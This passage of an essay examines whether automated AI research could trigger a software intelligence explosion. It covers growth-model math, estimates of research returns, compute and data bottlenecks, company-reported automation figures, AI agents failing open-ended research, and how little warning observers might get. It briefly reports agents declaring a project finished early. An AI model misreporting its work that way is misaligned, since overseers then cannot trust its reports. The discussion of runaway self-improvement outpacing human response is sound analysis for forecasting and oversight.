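dA/dt = ck^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this condition with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, and falls if r is below 1.

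Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r, the ratio of λ to β, is 1.39. With these values, when a company's software doubles in quality, the company needs about 65 per cent more research labour to maintain the same percentage growth, because ideas have become harder to find. The doubling provides 100 per cent more research labour, so growth speeds up by 31 per cent and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

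They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently need to halve the computing required to train a model of a given ability.

| Doublings | Months since full automation | Software quality | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |
| No limit | 19.0 | infinite | infinite |

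After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the old pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stop there, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add up the remaining doublings and get a blow-up after 19 months. If the 4.5-month doubling time describes the growth rate on the first day rather than the length of the first doubling, the blow-up comes after 16.7 months.

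Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Economists have checked equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion. Researchers also have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. Eventually r must fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

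The calculation begins only when machines do all the research, which they don't yet, but it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of machine researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times and a 60 per cent chance that progress then accelerates. It estimates roughly a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. These results depend heavily on the ranges it assumes.

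### Why λ is above 1

The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious. It would mean that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, but Chan and colleagues say that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide up the most valuable problems, which would tend to put λ below 1.

They explain in their supplement that they averaged estimates for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). But Ho and Whitfill say in a footnote that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic. They hope only that the ratio between λ and β is reasonably accurate, because the data are too poor to estimate the two separately.

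The ratio r alone determines whether progress speeds up, but the timing also depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, lowering λ to 1 moves the blow-up from 19 months to 26 and the tenfold speed-up from 17 to 23. Lowering λ to 0.5 moves the blow-up to about 49 months and the tenfold speed-up to about 44. The 17-month estimate is therefore much less certain than the claim that r may exceed 1.

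### What is known about r

When progress is steady, r is fairly easy to estimate. A constant growth rate means that added research labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so r equals the number of times output has doubled divided by the number of times research input has doubled.

Research productivity can fall steeply even in a field where r is far above 1, as it has for computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that hardware, agriculture and drug development all need ever more research to sustain the same rate of progress. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. However, Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which buys equipment as well as labour.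 In a software loop the hardware stays roughly fixed, so r would be lower.

For AI software, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but those for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

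They also estimated r using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Weighting compute at two thirds and staff at one third gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Chan and colleagues report only the estimates that use papers.

Both methods miss research done elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that counting academic research might raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies. Growth in computing power causes an error in the other direction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings larger gains in larger training runs, so some apparent software progress may come from hardware.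 If so, r with a fixed supply of chips would be lower than estimates from past data.

A more basic problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of machine researchers depends on how efficiently companies run them. Better training yields smarter models, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could also be too cautious, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

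Li and colleagues illustrate how this uncertainty affects a forecast date. They chose a probability distribution that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to the blow-up is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten.

### Chips, data and training runs

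The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Labour is a good substitute in the version of their model where small experiments are good enough, but the two are strong complements in the version where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that second case, extra researchers soon have too little compute to work with.

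Ho and Whitfill consider a case between these extremes, where a shortage of compute slows progress but doesn't completely stop it. Because compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, they cut every estimate of r by two thirds. This lowers their range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades. This is probably the most serious objection to the central estimates, and only better evidence on small experiments can settle it. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

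A bottleneck can still leave room for a large speed-up. Suppose that research input depends equally on compute K and labour L:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can never exceed K × (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour raises research input 32-fold, close to the limit of about 30 given in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. A year's progress would then take 12 days. With ρ = −1, the limit is only twofold. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

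Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can also learn from their own attempts when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. This method suits much of AI research but not biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

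Some research tasks may be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do. As in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, efficiency gains alone cannot make research more than ten times faster if people still do a tenth of the work. But if the next model learns to do half of the remaining tasks, the limit doubles to twenty times. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will prove hard.

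Ord's generation time can't be shorter than a training run, and the largest runs now take three months or more. The sixth doubling in the table above takes only about five weeks. To keep that pace, developers would have to get most of their gains by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training much faster, and it is unclear how far either can go.

### What the companies report

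Most measurements of automated research come from AI companies themselves, though other publications often report them. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, gives figures for Google in *递归自我改进* (2026) and describes OpenAI's index of a model's ability to help with AI research in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures, and Li and colleagues report how long OpenAI's agents work.

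| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google's production code written by AI | Over 75% | Google, via Huxiu |
| Google's code changes with little human interaction | 11.9% | Google, via Huxiu |
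| Running time of OpenAI's agents per human workday | 3.1 workdays in August 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's index | 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of automation, as the two rows for Google show. AI writes three quarters of the code, but people remain closely involved in nearly nine tenths of the changes. OpenAI has not published the tasks in its index or how it weights them, so a score of 57.9 per cent does not show how close its AI is to any particular goal. Li and colleagues similarly warn that hours of agent running time do not measure E, the effective research labour in the model.

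Anthropic's 26 per cent is the closest measure of the model's input, though Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI may also speed up the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

On 5 November, METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, which found that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". By that estimate, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful,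 saying that it might help competitors. The result is still better evidence than the share of code written by AI, because it measures progress directly.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026, *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*). OpenAI both set this goal and judged that it had met it. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

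The claims have grown stronger since then, though the evidence is thin. The Random Archivist writes in *2027*, a personal blog, that OpenAI rated a new Astra model "High" in November for its ability to improve AI. The blog also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill".

### Two rejected papers

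In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the companies, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, web access and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference paper.

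R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that two papers written by AI agents received failing scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote everything up without help. But they struggled to decide which ideas were worth the time, and kept pursuing approaches that had stopped working. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them. Neither agent used half of its budget, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

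Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review, though for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Still, the failures concern judgement about what to try next. This is hard to check with a program, and METR's newer tests also found it weak. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

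### Whether the loop sustains itself

An AI system can improve another system without starting Good's loop. In July the start-up Weco announced that its system AIDE² had spent eight days rewriting the code of another AI agent, and that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. AIDE² found seven successive improvements, some of which helped on tasks it had not seen. However, Huxiu points out that nobody has shown the improved agent is better at making the next improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reviewed the research and found a few limited cases of systems that had become better at improving themselves, but none that reliably accelerated.

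Tom Cunningham and colleagues propose a stricter test for a whole company in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without adding human researchers or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains have not yet reached this threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

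AI clearly speeds up AI research already, but the available measurements, including METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic, can't show that the speed-up is self-sustaining. Better tools could double the pace just once, permanently steepening the trend. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep raising the pace even if the company stopped buying chips and hiring people. To check for such a loop, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and machine researchers, which the companies don't publish.

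### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues ask how long it would take to recognise a self-sustaining loop. In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random and each improve the software by the same percentage. The ideas arrive either at a steady rate or at an accelerating rate, as Chan and colleagues' values imply. An observer sees every idea and knows the starting rate and exactly how fast it would accelerate. She must decide whether it is accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

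| Improvement per idea | Ideas needed | Months until she can decide | Average months left before the blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is and the model leaves out compute and data. But the numbers show why a few large breakthroughs would give less warning than many small ones. With only a handful of events, a run of short gaps could easily be luck. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until research is already moving at more than ten times its starting speed.

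A real observer would know much less. Even counting ideas is difficult. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, and a day later withdrew three because of a sign error. There might also be too little time left to respond. If progress comes in doublings and a government needs twelve months to respond, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the blow-up. Chan and colleagues' calculation begins at 4.5 months, which would already be too late.

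Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement takes some fixed time to reach the machines that do the research, however short, software quality stays finite on every date. But it can still grow very fast. With a delay of three months and the same value of r, quality eventually squares about every 6.4 months, so software that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold after about half a year and a trillionfold after about a year.
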